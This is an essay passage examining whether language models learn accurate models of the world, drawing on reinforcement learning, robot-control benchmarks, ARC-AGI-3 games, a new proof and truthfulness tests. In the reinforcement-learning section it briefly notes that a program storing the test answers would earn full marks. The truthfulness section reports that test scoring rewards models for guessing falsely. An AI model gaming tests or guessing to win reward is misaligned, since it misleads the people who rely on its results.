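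The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University draw a different lesson from the cave. They call text a lossy compression of reality and train models on images and video as well. Levine's argument suggests that the extra footage won't help much unless the model has a way to tell which details matter, and he thinks a goal can provide one. Someone who watches recordings of every sport for a year and then has to play tennis will have learned less about tennis than someone who knew from the start that they would have to play it.

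A copy of human thinking could still be good at dealing with the world, since people's thinking is largely about the world. But if Levine is right, language models should do best at tasks that people think through in words, and worst at skills that people have but can't describe.

### Training on results

Text is no longer all that language models learn from. Developers also have them attempt tasks and then adjust them according to the results, which is called reinforcement learning. In a simple version for computer programs:

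1. The model receives a task, such as sorting a list, and writes eight programs.
2. A computer runs each program on some test lists. Suppose two work and score 1, and six fail and score 0.
3. The training procedure subtracts the average score, 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for each program that worked and −0.25 for each that failed.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the working programs more likely and the failed ones less likely.

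In text prediction, training raises log p(x), where x is something a person wrote. Here it raises

Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) log p(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the model's own i-th attempt, Rᵢ is its score and R̄ is the average score. If most programmers make the same mistake with empty lists, a model that predicts their code well will make it too. A test with an empty list penalises the mistake however common it is. The model also finds out what happens when it does something itself, which is the kind of evidence about causes that watching can't supply.

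Plato's prisoners can only watch, and they win prizes only for guessing what comes next. Learning from results removes both limits. A model trained this way is more like a prisoner who can throw stones at the puppets and wins a prize for knocking one over. But it still doesn't turn round to see them, because the results reach it as more tokens. It also learns only what the test measures, and a program that just stores the right answers for the test inputs would get full marks. If the environment is a simulation, the model learns about a world that programmers wrote.

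Models also get feedback while they work, without any change to their parameters. Levine points out that a robot can see when it has folded a T-shirt badly and try again, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out.

### Robots

In 2022, language models could only break a robot's task into steps, such as fetching a rag to clean up a spill, and other software had to produce the movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google then took a language model that could process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output gripper positions. By September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra could specify such positions well enough to briefly top one robotics ranking, ahead of specialised models.

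Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

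Some of the results fit Levine's argument. GPT-6.2 Astra always played the right melody on a toy piano and added a number on an abacus. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. People write far more about melodies and sums than about how to hold a wet plate. However, GPT-6.2 Astra also fitted a part onto a cart every time, a task people don't do by thinking in words.

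Tests on real robots show a similar division. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Two months later, the company XDOF tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that average success rose from 19.6% to 41.2%. The new model could tie a knot. It could also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts, so those failures didn't reflect a permanent limit.

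In a simulation called RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After being told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* concludes that language models lack physical common sense. But any of these models could presumably have written that people lift pots by the handles. The model seems to have failed to use knowledge it had, which is a different fault from representing pots incorrectly.

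None of this shows what text alone can teach, because these models also learn from images and from results. They may also have been trained specifically to control robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that language models that are better at programming are usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models. But GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring a rival are about nine times those predicted from its programming scores, and Playground suspects that developers have begun to tune their models for robot control.

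Performance also depends heavily on what the model has to control. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. So a model can walk a robot across a room even if it can't control the legs itself. Language models are also slow. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten, and each success took about half an hour and cost $115.

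Phillip Isola, one of the four researchers behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, wrote in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that the usual doubts about language models are "starting to melt away". Those doubts are that the models are too slow and understand space and causes poorly. In September he still thought dedicated systems performed far better, but by late November Playground ranked two language models above all of them.

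Like language models, which learn from written traces of human thought, the dedicated systems learn from recorded traces of human skill rather than directly from the world. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model then learns from the recordings. Robots have learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter this way, using cameras and no sense of force.

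### Games without instructions

A better test of Levine's idea would use a world that nobody has written about. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games released in March 2026, comes close. The player is told neither the rules nor the goal and has to discover both by trying things (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 had little to do with how well models understood the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. With that change, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

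ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with an adapted setup.

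ARC Prize, which runs the test, also examined how GPT-6 Astra played. In one game, Astra wrote compact notes on the current level, the direction a hub faced and the length of each mechanism, and it worked out which control did what. This is a world model in a fairly literal sense, and Astra built it from the game's responses to its own moves. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result vindicating but says nobody knows how robust the ability is.

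These games count against the idea that language models can only repeat what people have said about a subject. They count much less against Levine's view that the models copy how people think. A model that had copied the habit of guessing a rule, testing it and writing down the result could use that habit in a game nobody had described. People also designed the games, so the games may suit human ways of thinking better than an arbitrary world would.

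### Proofs

New theorems raise the same issue. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. According to the conjecture, if a network stays in one piece no matter which single link is removed, one can choose loops in it so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In a network formed by the edges of a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces do this, because each edge borders two faces.

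No one had written this proof before, so the model can't have copied it. Mathematics also provides unusually strict feedback. Programs such as Lean check every step of a proof written in their language and reject the proof if any step doesn't follow, however convincing it looks to a reader.

But the checker corrects only the logic. The theorem would be true even in a universe with no roads, wires or cubes, and a being like Chalmers's pure thinker could prove it without ever having sensed anything. Such proofs are good evidence that a model can represent abstract structure accurately, but they provide very little evidence about whether it knows how a plate behaves in a dishwasher. In July 2026, the model that had proved the conjecture was still doing badly at simple puzzle games on the standard test.

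### Whether larger models say fewer false things

Huh and colleagues drew a testable prediction from their hypothesis. If larger networks are converging on an accurate model of reality, they should make fewer false statements, provided their training data are varied and complete enough.

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans tested models with questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if models that predict text better also copy people's mistakes more faithfully. Later models, which developers had also trained on people's ratings of their answers, did better.

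OpenAI's 2025 tests of its models on questions about public figures are harder to interpret. The newer o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for the older o1, but the rate of false answers also rose, from 16% to 33%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o3 on both measures, with 36% correct and 48% false, as Huh and colleagues would expect.

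Another comparison that OpenAI published that year separates knowledge from guessing:

| Short factual questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The second model answered slightly fewer questions correctly but gave about a third as many false answers, because it declined to answer half of the questions. OpenAI's researchers blame false answers on the usual way of scoring tests. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that declines to answer gets nothing. The rate of false statements therefore depends heavily on what developers reward, so these figures don't test a prediction about size. Some facts also can't be inferred from others, so a network can't work out a birthday that its training data never mentioned, however accurate its model of reality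 is.

### Whether success needs an accurate picture

Philosophers of science have long argued that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. People make a similar argument about language models:

1. The models succeed at tasks that differ from anything in their training.
2. That would be an extraordinary coincidence if their internal structure didn't match the world they were dealing with.
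3. So their internal structure probably does match it.

The Gradient lists success on tests among the reasons people give for thinking next-token prediction produces models of the world. A common reply is that a language model only predicts tokens. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers that human brains also learn partly by predicting what they will sense next.

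A better reply is that skill in one domain doesn't require a general model of the world. The second step allows only for a match or a coincidence, but a system can also have structure that is right for one kind of task and useless elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues' taxi model, for example, worked on its usual routes but failed when forced off them. The theorem that capable agents must contain world models doesn't rule this out, because it applies to agents that succeed at a far wider range of goals than ten household tasks. If Playground is right that developers tune models for robots, some of the recent gains may be specialised too. Performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games is better evidence of general ability, because a player can't prepare for their particular rules.

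Feedback also helps a model succeed with an inaccurate representation. A robot that looks again after every movement can reach a cup even if its first estimate was ten centimetres out. Barenholtz quotes advice from Brooks that makes this point. Success is therefore weaker evidence of what a model had right beforehand when the model gets more feedback.

Researchers can test how much a model depends on feedback by removing some of it. RoboColiseum stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target. The model's success at following instructions fell only from 90% to 80%, but it needed 35.6 decisions per task instead of 16.7 and took nearly twice as long. RoboColiseum also removed the record of past actions in four versions of a task that involved putting a block in a box. GPT-6 Astra completed all four versions with the record and two without it. In the two failures, it picked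 up the block and then kept trying to put it down in the same wrong way.
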